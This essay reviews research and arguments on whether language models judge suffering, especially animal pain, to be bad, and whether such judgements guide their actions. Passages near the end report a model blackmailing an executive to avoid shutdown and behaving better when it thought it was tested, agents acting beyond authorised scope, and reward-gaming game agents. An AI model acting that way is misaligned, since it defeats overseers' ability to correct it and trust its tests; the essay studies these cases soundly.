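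A more direct test would follow one judgement through training. Developers save copies of a model at many points, and researchers could give each copy the same pairs of stories about the fox, with and without an excuse for the trap. If the base model already distinguished between the two versions, and post-training only made it answer more plainly, the judgement would have come mainly from the text. If the distinction appeared only after developers began using raters or written principles, more of the judgement would have come from the developers. Researchers could also check whether the weight the model gave to the fox's pain, relative to the price of its fur, changed at a different stage from its judgement that the pain was bad.

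## What models say about suffering, and why

Chatbots readily agree that pointless pain is bad. But when researchers ask them about animals, the questions usually involve pain that serves a human purpose, such as producing fox fur or cheaper eggs. Most of the tests from 2025 and 2026 therefore show more about how small a human benefit models will accept as justification for an animal's pain than about whether they think the pain is bad.

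### The pain of animals

Speciesism means giving a creature's interests less weight because of its species. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise it and object to it. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 1,003 remarks that fitted their definition, then checked them by hand. One speaker praises his new boots made of genuine buffalo hide. Another likes goose liver too much to care how producers make it. On average, 17 models classed 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong.

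Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that models can recognise speciesism but often fail to condemn it. But they did not show the remarks to people, and many people see nothing wrong with buffalo boots, so we can't tell from the 34% whether models are more lenient than we are. The remark about the boots also doesn't mention pain, so a model could accept it and still rate any suffering by the buffalo as bad.

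Models condemned 49% of the remarks about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. The amount of pain does not explain this order, because a pheasant that dies from a clean shot probably suffers much less than a chicken in a crowded shed. Western custom explains it better, since many countries restrict fur farming while meat is sold almost everywhere.

The researchers also asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The continuations went along with the phrase 59.4% of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but contained objections 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. Custom seems to explain this difference too, since there is little reason to think that a pig feels less pain from a knife than a dog does.

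Comparisons with people gave mixed results. Seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on a questionnaire where higher scores, up to 7, mean more speciesist attitudes. Americans had averaged about 3.6. But in a hypothetical where two boats were sinking and only one could be saved, the models nearly always chose to save a single human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Adults favoured the human less strongly than the models did, and children aged five to nine even less strongly.

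In another dilemma, a human and a chimpanzee are dying and there is only enough medicine for one. People favoured the human even when the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities. Every model showed no preference when the two had equal abilities, and five of the seven chose the chimpanzee when its abilities were greater. The descriptions gave both patients the same capacity for suffering, so something else evidently affected the models' choices, perhaps the kind of life each patient stood to lose. Jotautaitė and colleagues add that mentioning mental abilities at all may have led the models to use them.

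Those dilemmas are about whose life to save, so a model's answers may be a poor guide to how it compares pains. A more direct test would be to ask the model whether the only dose of painkiller should go to a man with a broken finger or a chimpanzee with a crushed leg.

Models can also abandon a view about animals when a user argues with them. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,623 conversations with seven models. The user starts with an ordinary question that happens to involve an animal, such as which citrus-spray bark collar to buy, then asks directly about the animal's welfare, and then pushes back three times, for example by claiming that the science of animal pain is unsettled. An AI judge scored from 0 to 1 how firmly the model kept to its stated view. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76 and Gemini Flash Lite 0.31. Across all models, the average was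 0.60 for companion animals, 0.52 for wild ones, 0.46 for farmed ones and 0.40 for invertebrates.

Some of that ranking may come from the conversations rather than the animals, since a chat about a dog's collar differs in many ways from one about boiling a lobster. When Luong and colleagues changed only the animal in a scenario, the difference was just 0.027, although some of the swaps were between similar animals, such as crayfish and shrimps. The scores are also not very reliable. During the three rounds of pushback, the AI judge's scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.47, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at only 0.21. A low score for shrimps isn't clearly a moral failing either, because a model's concessions about shrimps may reflect doubt that they feel anything.

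*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents, giving them booking tools and requests for outings in 13 places. The options included bullfights, camel rides and marine parks as well as outings that harmed no animals, and no request mentioned animal welfare. An agent that chose at random would have avoided the harmful options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 19% and 40%.

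The test can't establish that the models are as callous as the comparison with chance suggests. Brazilek and colleagues wrote the harmful option to fit the customer's request best, and they acknowledge that an agent might choose it for that reason alone. A human travel agent might also book the bullfight, but they have not yet tested this. The differences between the 13 places are more useful because they bear on where the models' judgements come from.

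### Asking models what matters

None of those tests measures what a model would conclude about suffering if it thought the whole question through. One writer on machine ethics tested this informally in 2025 and 2026, in about 20 to 30 exchanges with models including Gemini 3, Grok 4 and Perplexity's research tool. In the longer prompts, he told the model to play a rational and unbiased philosopher, or an observer of the universe, who reasons from first principles and ignores other people's opinions unless they are correct. He then asked whether some things matter more than others and are worth doing something about, and invited the model to argue for "no" if it thought that was the answer.

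The models answered yes and listed suffering, wellbeing and consciousness as the things that mattered. When he asked only "Does anything matter?", they tended to give existentialist or nihilist answers, in which the universe has no purpose and people have to find or make their own. They would also argue for nihilism at length if he asked.

In the most elaborate exchange, he had Gemini write a prompt for unbiased moral reasoning and pasted it into a new chat. Gemini's answer was that the quality of conscious experience matters and that relieving unwanted suffering comes first. Its argument against nihilism was a wager that we should act as if experience matters, because reducing suffering is far better than causing it if experience does matter, and our choice makes no difference if nothing matters.

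This wager covers only one thing that might matter, which is experience. Someone could substitute family honour and conclude, by the same steps, that we should act as if honour matters. The prompt also supplied part of the answer, since it listed "the minimization of suffering" as one of four sample conclusions and allowed reasoning along the lines of Pascal's wager. Gemini had written those hints itself, so they may show what it already tended to say, but the second chat was not really independent of the first.

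The trials have other limits. One person wrote the prompts, chose the examples and interpreted the answers, and nobody scored the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. He tested no base models. Perplexity's tool searched the web as it answered and cited organisations that campaign to reduce suffering, so its answer partly reported their views. Anyone can repeat the exchanges, which is an advantage, but so far they give more reason to run an experiment than to draw a conclusion.

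### Rival explanations

If the pattern is real, models might name suffering for several reasons. The writer considered these and favoured the idea that models reached that answer by reasoning.

#### Harmlessness training

The writer doubts that assistants say suffering matters mainly because companies train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, though "suffering matters" does sound kinder than "nothing matters". A model trained to avoid nihilism should not offer it in reply to a short question or defend it on request, yet some did. He also got much the same answers from a version of a Mistral model whose post-training was so permissive that it would explain how to build a bomb.

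Neither objection is decisive. Training a model to stop refusing requests doesn't necessarily change what it says about suffering. And an assistant may have learned to answer "Does anything matter?" with a sympathetic talk about meaning, and also learned from its raters that suffering is the safe thing to call important.

Developers can also teach a model this view directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training data built on 500 questions about subjects from household pests to clothing. The answers follow a written principle that moral consideration should depend on the capacity to suffer, not on species. Someone who did not know about this training could easily think the model had arrived at the principle through its own reflection.

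The researchers could also replace the moral reasons in an answer with practical ones, such as cost or cleanliness. An experiment could use this method to test whether a model taught only to recommend moving a spider outdoors because it is cleaner would mention the spider's suffering when asked what matters.

Harmlessness training is unlikely to fully explain what models say about suffering, because base models already contain much of ordinary moral judgement. But it could explain why suffering comes before justice or loyalty in their answers.

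#### Leading prompts

A request to be rational, unbiased and guided by evidence may steer a model towards utilitarian writing, where those words are common. The writer replies that "rational" should steer it just as much towards Immanuel Kant, who based ethics on duties, and that some shorter prompts gave similar results.

But the wording of the question strongly influences the answer. A natural answer to "What matters?" names something of value, such as "suffering and wellbeing", while an answer to "What must I never do?" would tend to name a duty. Even the shorter prompts had the model take the view of an observer of the universe, which is very close to the outside view from which Nagel argued that anyone's pain matters. Answering from that view excludes most of the reasons a person might have for caring more about her own child than about a stranger.

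Wording can have large effects on models' choices. When Brazilek and colleagues told the travel agents that their company cared about people, animals and places, the rate at which the agents avoided harmful outings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. To measure the effect of wording in the trials about what matters, researchers could vary the role and the question separately. They could have a model answer as an impartial observer, a loyal citizen and a devout monk, and ask it in each role both what matters and how one ought to live.

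#### An average of written ethics

A model asked about ethics may blend what people have written on the subject. Nearly every moral theory except nihilism gives suffering some importance, so the blend would rank suffering near the top. The writer objects that philosophers have written more about Aristotle and Kant than about the utilitarians, so a blend should favour virtue or duty. When he asked models to answer as the average philosopher would, they gave more room to virtue and justice.

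A moral claim can be widely shared even if the theory most associated with it is not. Suppose 40% of authors are Kantians, 30% are Aristotelians, 20% are utilitarians and 10% are nihilists. Utilitarianism comes third, but if everyone except the nihilists agrees that suffering matters, 90% of authors accept that claim. A model that reproduced the claims most authors share would therefore include the claim that suffering matters, even if it wasn't utilitarian.

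This does not explain why the models chose consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, when he made them pick between theories. Other models may not share that preference. Tlaie (2024) found that the proprietary models he tested were mostly utilitarian, while those with freely available weights mostly favoured an ethics based on values. These models are now old, but the split suggests that a company's training can affect which theory a model favours.

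The travel agents provide some evidence that models tend to avoid what writers object to. They avoided the harmful option 83% of the time when it was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, 45% for elephant rides in Thailand, 2% for camel rides in Morocco and 1% for a marine park in Orlando. Brazilek and colleagues used web searches, news articles and Wikipedia to estimate how much of the public discussion of each activity was about animal welfare. The larger this share, the more often the models avoided the activity, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The total amount of criticism predicted their choices less well, with a correlation of 0.30. With only 13 activities, either correlation could be far off, and the researchers could not inspect the training text. Still, if the models were responding to the welfare of the animals themselves, it is hard to see why they would usually avoid the dolphin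 swim in Hawaii but almost never avoid a Florida park with dolphins.

Kirgis found that models differ in which moral concerns they stress. A plain average would also make them resemble one another, so something must be adjusting the average. Post-training is an obvious candidate.

The writer also considers a cruder version, in which models just repeat whatever people usually say. He thinks the short question refutes it, because such a model's answers would be as gloomy after the long prompt as after the short one. But such a model could give opposite answers without any moral reasoning, by continuing each prompt in the usual way. On the internet, "Does anything matter?" often opens a brooding monologue, and a careful request for first principles often opens an essay on ethics. The trials do rule out a model that ignores the wording of the question.

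#### A human bias that models cannot overcome

All the training text comes from people, or from machines trained on people's writing, so if people are wrong about suffering, a model might be unable to correct the error through any amount of reasoning. The writer finds this argument too general. People also write constantly about honour, punishment and fairness, so human bias alone doesn't explain why the models put suffering first. He also points out that people can overcome some of their biases. For example, someone who knows she always underestimates how long a job will take can double her estimate.

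But she learned about that bias by missing deadlines. If people attach too much or too little importance to suffering, no comparable failure shows them their mistake. A model could notice and correct people's inconsistencies, such as those about pigs and dogs, but it would have more trouble noticing an error that everyone makes consistently. This explanation is therefore hard to test and remains open.

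#### Reasoning from knowledge of the world

The writer prefers the explanation that models use what they learned from their training text, which describes nerves, emotions, injuries and animal behaviour. From this a model might work out that some creatures have experiences, that some experiences are awful for whoever has them, and that nothing in a lifeless universe could matter in the same way. He gives three main reasons. First, the explanation fits all his findings, including the short question, which may not prompt any reasoning. Second, models that take on a role usually try to play it well, so one told to be unbiased should manage it to some extent. Third, it would be odd if a system that came to understand science and art better than we do had a blind spot only for ethics.

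The first reason is weak because several of the other explanations can also fit the findings. The second reason is about playing a role well. A model told to play good chess has learned from games that somebody won or lost, but it has no comparable results to show whether its ethics were unbiased. The third reason assumes that there is something in ethics to understand beyond what people think, which is the question we wanted to answer.

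Facts about nerves can establish that a burn is awful for the person who has it, but concluding that a stranger has a reason to want it to stop requires a further step, which Nagel defends and others reject. A model's training text contains his argument and many like it, so even if the model reasons flawlessly about pain, it might be repeating an argument from that text.

The animal tests count somewhat against this explanation. If models worked out their judgements from what pain is like, they should treat a pig much as they treat a dog. Models trained to reason before answering did not reliably do better. DeepSeek's reasoning model condemned 8 percentage points more of the speciesist remarks than its ordinary model did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini came 16th out of 17. However, those tests asked for quick labels, and a model that reasoned about pigs for longer might reject its first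 answer.

A small experiment posted on a forum is presented as evidence for the reasoning account, but its flaws show how easily such tests go wrong. The experimenter told models that they ran a mining company on a distant planet and could safely and legally force an intelligent native species to work unpaid. Four models gave verdicts, 20 times each. In 50% of its trials, Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, rejected the plan because of what the creatures were like, and Qwen 3 32B did so in 80%. If the two models did not really differ, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten. The instructions also told the models to work out what the creatures' behaviour implied about their inner states, and then what followed from overriding their interests, so the models did not have to notice the moral problem for themselves. Although the planet was invented, the scenario still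 clearly resembled slavery, which every model has read about. One person classified the answers, and he reports 97 verdicts against the plan although only 80 trials produced a verdict.

Harmlessness training alone does not seem enough to explain what models say about suffering. The other four explanations remain open, and several may be true together. For example, a model might learn from common writing that suffering matters, raters might reinforce that answer, and the model might then use some real reasoning to apply it when prompted to be impartial.

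### Whether a model's agreement is evidence

If every chatbot says that pain is bad, does that give us any more reason to believe it? A debunking argument claims that a belief lacks support because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Applied to models, it goes like this:

1. A model says that pain is bad because its training text and its raters said so.
2. This training would have led the model to say so whether or not pain is bad.
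3. If the cause of a statement would have produced it whether or not it was true, the statement is not evidence that it is true.
4. So a model's saying that pain is bad is not evidence that pain is bad.

The argument does not conclude that pain is fine. It concludes only that we should not count the model as a witness.

Some invented probabilities make this more exact. Suppose a model trained on human text would say "pain is bad" with probability 0.98 if that is true and 0.97 if it is false. Someone who was 80% confident beforehand should now have a confidence of

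(0.8 × 0.98) / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.97) ≈ 0.802

The model's agreement raised her confidence from 80% to 80.2%. Ten such models would raise it to only about 81.6%, even if their answers were independent, which they are not, because the models share much of their training text. Disagreement would be stronger evidence, since on the same figures a model that failed to say that pain is bad should lower her confidence to about 73%.

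A defender of the models could reject the second premise. If people write that pain is bad because they have felt it and noticed that it is, then what they write depends on the truth, and so, indirectly, does what a model says. Similarly, a ledger of thermometer readings is evidence of the temperature even if the clerk who copied them knows nothing about the weather. That seems right, but the ledger adds nothing for someone who has already read the thermometer. We already know what people think about pain, so treating a model's statements as further evidence would count the same testimony twice.

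This defence also requires human judgements to depend on the truth, and a similar debunking argument applies to them. Animals that hated being burned avoided fire and left more offspring. Natural selection would therefore have led our ancestors to hate burns, and perhaps to call them bad, whether or not pain was bad in any further sense. If this kind of explanation discredits what models say about suffering, it seems to discredit human judgements too.

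People can answer the argument that inherited beliefs about suffering are doubtful in a way that models may not be able to. A woman with a burnt hand knows her pain is awful because she feels it. Evolution may explain why burns hurt, but that doesn't cast doubt on what she observes. A model that feels nothing has no such observation to report. But this reply covers only her own pain. She cannot feel a stranger's burn, so the argument still applies to her belief that the stranger's pain matters too.

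Another reply is that natural selection also shaped our eyesight and reasoning, and we trust those after checking them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a version of this reply in another trial by the same writer, calling the evolutionary argument a warning about our moral faculties rather than a refutation of morality. The comparison is limited because we can check what we see with a ruler, but we mostly check moral beliefs against other moral beliefs, and selection may have distorted all of them in the same direction.

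The argument is much weaker for anyone who thinks that badness depends on what people care about, or would care about after reflection. On that view, human judgements could not be wholly unrelated to the truth about what is bad, and a model that reported them accurately would be a reasonable guide to it.

### Training a model without ethics

A model's judgement that pain is bad would be stronger evidence if the model had never read that claim. Suppose such a model would reach this judgement with probability 0.6 if pain is bad and 0.2 if it is not. Its agreement would raise someone's confidence that pain is bad from 80% to about 92%.

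The writer who ran the trials has proposed, roughly, that developers train a base model on text without moral philosophy or politics, or start from an ordinary base model. They would then train it to solve problems in science and everyday reasoning, leaving out ethical dilemmas and any training to be a pleasant assistant. Next, they would ask it to make the best case that some things matter and the best case that good and bad are human inventions, compare the two, and decide how to act. Finally, the model would suggest changes to itself that fit its conclusion. People would make the changes if they seemed sensible, then repeat the process.

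The first obstacle to filtering out moral judgement is that it appears throughout human writing. Kant and newspaper opinion pages would be fairly easy to delete, but judgement is also implicit in other texts. In a novel where a boy pulls the legs off a frog, the author's opinion of him is usually clear, and a nursing manual is written on the assumption that pain should be relieved. Even single words such as "cruel", "victim" and "abuse" imply a moral judgement. A filter strict enough to remove all this would also remove most of what the model could learn about pain, and might leave too little text to train a model that reasons well.

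The results would therefore be hard to interpret. If the model answered that pain was bad, the filter might have missed some moral text. If it answered that nothing mattered, it might not have understood the question. Researchers could look for a gradual effect by training several models and removing more from each one's training text: first moral philosophy, then explicit moral vocabulary as well, then fiction. They would also need a test that does not reward familiarity with the words alone. For a passage about animals, *Assert, don't describe* (2026) uses pairs of endings that share most of their vocabulary. One ending favours the animals, and the other acknowledges their welfare but favours something else.

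The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 also rest on a more basic assumption, that the model's reasoning responds to whether pain is bad. Nobody has explained how it would. If the model would say "bad" with probability 0.6 whether or not pain is bad, its agreement is no evidence that pain is bad, however clean its training text was. If we trusted its reasoning because it reached the answer we expected, we would be relying entirely on our own intuition. The proposal's last step has the same weakness, because people decide which of the model's changes to itself are sensible.

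Adding a false moral judgement to the training data might be more practical than removing all the true ones. Researchers could insert text in which people condemn something harmless, such as whistling after dark, as terrible in itself, about as often as real writers condemn pain. They could then ask the model to reason impartially about both. A model that only repeated its text would keep condemning both, while one that reasoned from what it knew about whistling and pain might give up the first judgement and keep the second. Even that would not prove that the model had understood for itself why pain is bad, because people have often written that a habit that hurts nobody cannot be wrong, and the model could be repeating them.

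## Whether the judgement guides what a model does

Someone who lets a model make decisions may not need its output to be good evidence about whether pain is bad, as long as the model acts as if pain were bad. The imaginary pest-control model didn't act that way. Its output described the fox's hour in the trap as bad, but it scheduled only one visit a day.

Here, a model is "moved to prevent pain" if it is more likely to choose an option because that option prevents pain. This definition concerns only the model's choices, so a model that feels nothing could meet it.

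The judgement might also influence a model slightly without stopping it from choosing badly. The writer who asked chatbots what matters has described agents as subject to several forces, each pushing towards some actions more than others. The agent takes the action with the largest total push. Suppose the fox's pain pushes the scheduling model towards buying a sensor with a strength of 2, and the instruction to save money pushes it towards daily visits with a strength of 3. The model will choose daily visits. If sensors became cheaper and the second push fell to 1, it would buy the sensor, whereas a model that gave the pain no weight would keep choosing daily visits. Researchers therefore can't conclude from one bad timetable that the judgement has no influence. They have to vary the amount of pain and the cost of preventing it.

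### The amoralist

Many philosophers accept motivational internalism, which Bromwich (2013) defines as the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something will necessarily have some motivation to do it. The motivation can be weak. A woman who thinks she ought to check a trap in the snow may stay in bed because she would rather sleep, and most internalists also make allowances for depression and weakness of will. Externalists deny that the connection between judgement and motivation is necessary. They think moral judgements usually move people because most people also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

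The test case is the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgements but does not care about them. An example would be a professor who writes excellent papers on animal suffering and gives her students sound advice, but walks past the trapped fox without any wish to open the trap. An externalist can say that she judges the fox's pain to be bad and is indifferent to it, while an internalist has to say that she isn't really making the judgement. The internalist might say that she doesn't fully understand moral words, or that she uses them in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, where "bad" means roughly what other people call bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who, wanting a shorter sentence, tells a judge that he knows what he did was "wrong".

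The main argument for internalism, from the philosopher Michael Smith, is that it easily explains why people's motivation changes when their moral judgements do. If a cook becomes convinced that it is wrong to boil lobsters alive, we expect him to become less willing to do it. Smith thinks externalists must say that the cook wants to do whatever is right and has just learned that this includes sparing lobsters. He objects that a good person cares about the lobster itself. Externalists such as Sigrun Svavarsdottir reply that a wish to be moral can lead someone to care about lobsters directly, and that this concern can then persist without the wish.

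The dispute remains open. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% externalism.

A chatbot that condemns pain but ignores it when writing timetables looks a lot like the professor. An internalist would probably say that it reports human judgements without making any, and an externalist could say that it makes the judgement but lacks the desire to act on it. Philosophers can therefore disagree about what to call the chatbot's state while agreeing about what it will do. Smith's argument does suggest an experiment, in which researchers change a model's judgement about something and see whether its choices change too.

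### The orthogonality thesis

A more intelligent model might give better moral answers without caring any more about morality. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, almost any final goal could in principle go with almost any level of intelligence, so a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach.

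Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays could be as intelligent as anyone in this sense, and could use that skill to arrange an agonising operation on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. He accepts some minor exceptions to the thesis, such as that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

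*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) describes the "motivating belief objection", the idea that some true beliefs, perhaps including "pointless pain is bad", might motivate anyone who holds them. If so, and if more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would have to acquire some goals and could not have others.

Bostrom's paper already answers this objection in several ways. David Hume thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivating belief, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring that belief. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them,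 because an agent could plan flawlessly but lack the faculty needed to understand them.

This last answer defends the thesis but makes it less informative. Suppose that fully understanding pain makes an agent want to prevent it, and that nearly every practical way of building a superintelligence gives it that understanding. The thesis would still be true, because an indifferent superintelligence would be possible, but we would be unlikely to build one.

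Some philosophers think a superintelligence might act on its judgement of what is good. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), Peter Singer suggests that if beings who reason well are better able to take an impartial view, there is some reason to think superintelligent beings will do as much good as they can without any special effort on our part. Wolfhart Totschnig (2019) expects a superintelligence to pursue a goal that makes sense given its understanding of the world and itself. If there are objective facts about value, he thinks it will discover them and set its goals accordingly. If there are none, he is less optimistic and thinks it might have values that reflect its own history, adopt a goal arbitrarily, or do nothing at all.

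Dung replies to arguments of this kind that being able to reason about morality is different from wanting to act on it. A machine that only wanted to make paperclips could write the best ethics papers. It could also consider adopting a better goal, but it would normally expect to make fewer paperclips as a result, so it would have no motive to change. People do revise their goals after reflection, and Dung offers two explanations for the difference. An AI's final goal may be more like our most basic drives, such as those for food and air, which do not change when we reflect on them. Or AI systems may be unlike us in this respect.

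Dung also answers an argument by Olle Häggström that combines internalism with moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths:

1. There are objective moral truths, and it is possible to know them.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to act morally.

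Dung objects that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction that a machine that learns enough ethics will start to care. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will conclude that it never made a sincere moral judgement, but the machine is no less dangerous for that. So if internalism is true, premise 2 assumes too much, because the machine may know everything that the amoral professor knows and still not make the judgements that bring motivation.

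The best evidence for the thesis from existing systems comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward its developers define. Dung points out that developers can train a system to be excellent at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because that earned more points than playing the game properly. He leaves open whether almost any reward would also work for a system with a wide range of practical abilities, since learning those might require particular kinds of reward. The goals of a system that only learned to predict text are also harder to identify.

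The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not how likely a language model is to be indifferent to pain. A model trained on human writing is not a random choice from all possible minds. Bostrom himself says that an AI copied from a human brain might keep that person's motives, although he warns that they could become corrupted in the process. Learning from text is a much looser kind of copying, and the thesis leaves open whether such training gives a model human motives as well as human judgements.

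### An argument about conscious agents

The writer who asked chatbots what matters has also argued that for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would make it act morally. This seems to contradict the orthogonality thesis. He defines acting morally as giving weight to the experiences of others fairly impartially, and doing so because one's own reasoning has found those experiences important. A robot that happened to do good at random would not qualify, nor would a four-year-old who behaves well only because she can't bear to upset her parents.

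His argument has roughly these steps:

1. A conscious agent can feel good and bad, and its knowledge affects what it does.
2. True beliefs generally help an agent get what it wants, so an agent that learns enough will come to act on reliable knowledge. This is what he means by acting rationally.
3. A conscious agent can learn what intense suffering is like, and that others can feel it too.
4. To a rational agent that knows this, suffering seems to matter more than other things, whoever feels it.
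5. A rational agent acts on what seems to it to matter most.
6. So with enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally.

The fourth step is the weakest, specifically the words "whoever feels it". The writer supports this part mainly with the case of the two buttons, but readers might press the second button out of ordinary sympathy. The second step doesn't support it either. An agent learns to act on true beliefs because doing so is rewarded, but helping a stranger often leaves the agent worse off. An agent could understand a stranger's agony perfectly and use that knowledge to bargain with him.

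The writer uses much the same wager that Gemini gave him to argue that an agent can't settle into thinking that nothing matters. The wager works against nihilism but not against egoism, the view that only one's own experiences matter. Suppose an agent gives nihilism a probability of 0.5, egoism 0.3 and impartial morality 0.2, and can spare a stranger 100 units of suffering by accepting 50 itself. The value of helping is 0 if nihilism is true, −50 if egoism is, and 100 − 50 = 50 if impartial morality is. The expected value is 0.3 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −5, so the agent does not help. The writer does mention that conscious AIs might all become egoists, and calls this a way he could be very wrong.

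Cruel people seem to be counterexamples. The writer replies that such people know far less than a conscious agent could, and asks what the worst person imaginable would do after a week of the worst experiences anyone has ever had. Many people would probably become kinder, but some might become determined never to suffer like that again, whatever the harm to others. The reply also makes the claim hard to test, because a defender can always say that a badly behaved agent does not yet know enough.

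Even if the claim is true, it conflicts with the orthogonality thesis less than it seems to. It implies that for each agent there is some knowledge that would make it act morally, but an agent could learn everything about chemistry and finance without acquiring that knowledge. The writer also says that the argument does not apply to current language models. He calls them a perfect example of systems that do not start acting morally when they learn more, since a base model will continue a bigoted text with more bigotry, and the training that makes a model helpful could also make it say almost anything harmful. He thinks that an AI that began to act morally without moral instructions would be evidence for his view. A model trained on human text would be a poor test of this, because it could have learned its good behaviour from the text.

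### Whether grasping human values was the hard part

Models trained on human text know a lot about what people value, and researchers disagree about how encouraging that is for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Much of the dispute is about what researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to expect. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote an essay in which a man wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, which a genie could grant by throwing her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which follows Mickey Mouse's order to fill a cauldron so literally that it floods the room.

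GPT-4 would not make those mistakes if someone asked it for advice. Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He agrees that they never expected AI to fail to understand human values. But he says they also thought it would be hard to write down a function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. An AI that merely understood human values would not provide that function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when people ask it which outcomes are good, and Barnett thinks its answers are nearly as good as an average person's. Developers could therefore use a later model like it as the scoring function.

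Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected superintelligences to have trouble modelling reality accurately, including human preferences. By MIRI's account, the difficulty was always making an AI care about those preferences. Soares added that the hard part of specifying values was always finding concepts that would still be safe if a powerful system pursued them as far as it could, rather than knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour when your car has a flat tyre.

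Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. One commenter tried to reconcile them by considering how much information developers have to put into a system. A description of everything people value would be enormous, and developers could hardly expect to get it right by luck. An instruction to ask GPT what is good is very short and could make the task easier, but developers would still have to build a system motivated to follow that instruction and nothing else.

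Soares's point about pushing concepts to their limits is a serious problem for Barnett's proposal. A model that scores farming plans by how much the animals suffer might mistakenly give a perfect score to one terrible plan in every 1,000. Someone who asks it about a few plans will probably never notice. But a planning system that searches 10,000 plans for the highest score will come across about ten of these mistakes, and may well choose one. Models do make mistakes of this kind. For example, GPT-4o-mini judged lashing a pony with a blade of grass almost as harshly as using a whip. GPT-4 gave the human answer to fewer than half of the dilemmas that Nie and colleagues tested, so "nearly as good as an average person" describes it best on easy cases.

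*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* also considers whether GPT-4 might only predict human morality and not care about it. Barnett accepts that this is conceivable but finds it less plausible than the simpler explanation that GPT-4's good behaviour generalises as we would expect a person's to. The other side disputes this comparison with people. When a friend says that cruelty is wrong and treats her own dog well, we expect her to treat other dogs well too, because we know a lot about how people work. We have less reason to expect such consistency from a language model, so we have to look at what models do.

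### When statements and choices come apart

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Shen and colleagues asked models how far they endorsed various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or rejected those values. The scenarios covered 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The models' choices often did not match their stated values, and the gap varied considerably between models and situations. However, choosing from a written list is still answering a question, and a model whose choices matched its stated values might behave differently when carrying out a task.

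In one simulation from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a model manages a company's email and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway. They seem to have judged it wrong but been influenced more by something else, although the written reasoning may not be what produced the choice. The researchers designed the story to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. In a version that prompted Claude to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. So a model's good behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

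In 2026, several developers reported that their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. These incidents show that a model that gives good answers about right and wrong can still do things its developers have forbidden. They don't show whether an agent thought its action was wrong, thought it was acceptable, or never considered the question. They are even weaker evidence about whether a model's judgements about pain guide its actions, because an agent that breaks into a computer system might still make an effort to spare an animal pain.

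The travel agents that booked bullfights and camel rides are closer to the case of the fox. They avoided harmful outings much more often when told that their company cared about people, animals and places, although this taught them nothing new about bulls or camels. So these models seem to have already had a concern for animals that was inactive until the instructions prompted it. But they may simply have been obeying a hint about what their employer wanted. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could make the welfare facts more prominent without mentioning what the company cares about. They could also ask the same models, in separate conversations, what they think of bullfighting.

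Facts that should make no difference can also affect a model's choices. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had models act as a character who has to make a moral decision. In one case, Alex has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before deciding, the model reads about something unrelated that Alex did in the past, which was good, neutral or bad. The researchers combined 360 of these past actions with 120 decisions, and rotated the labels on the options so that a preference for a letter such as A would not distort the results.

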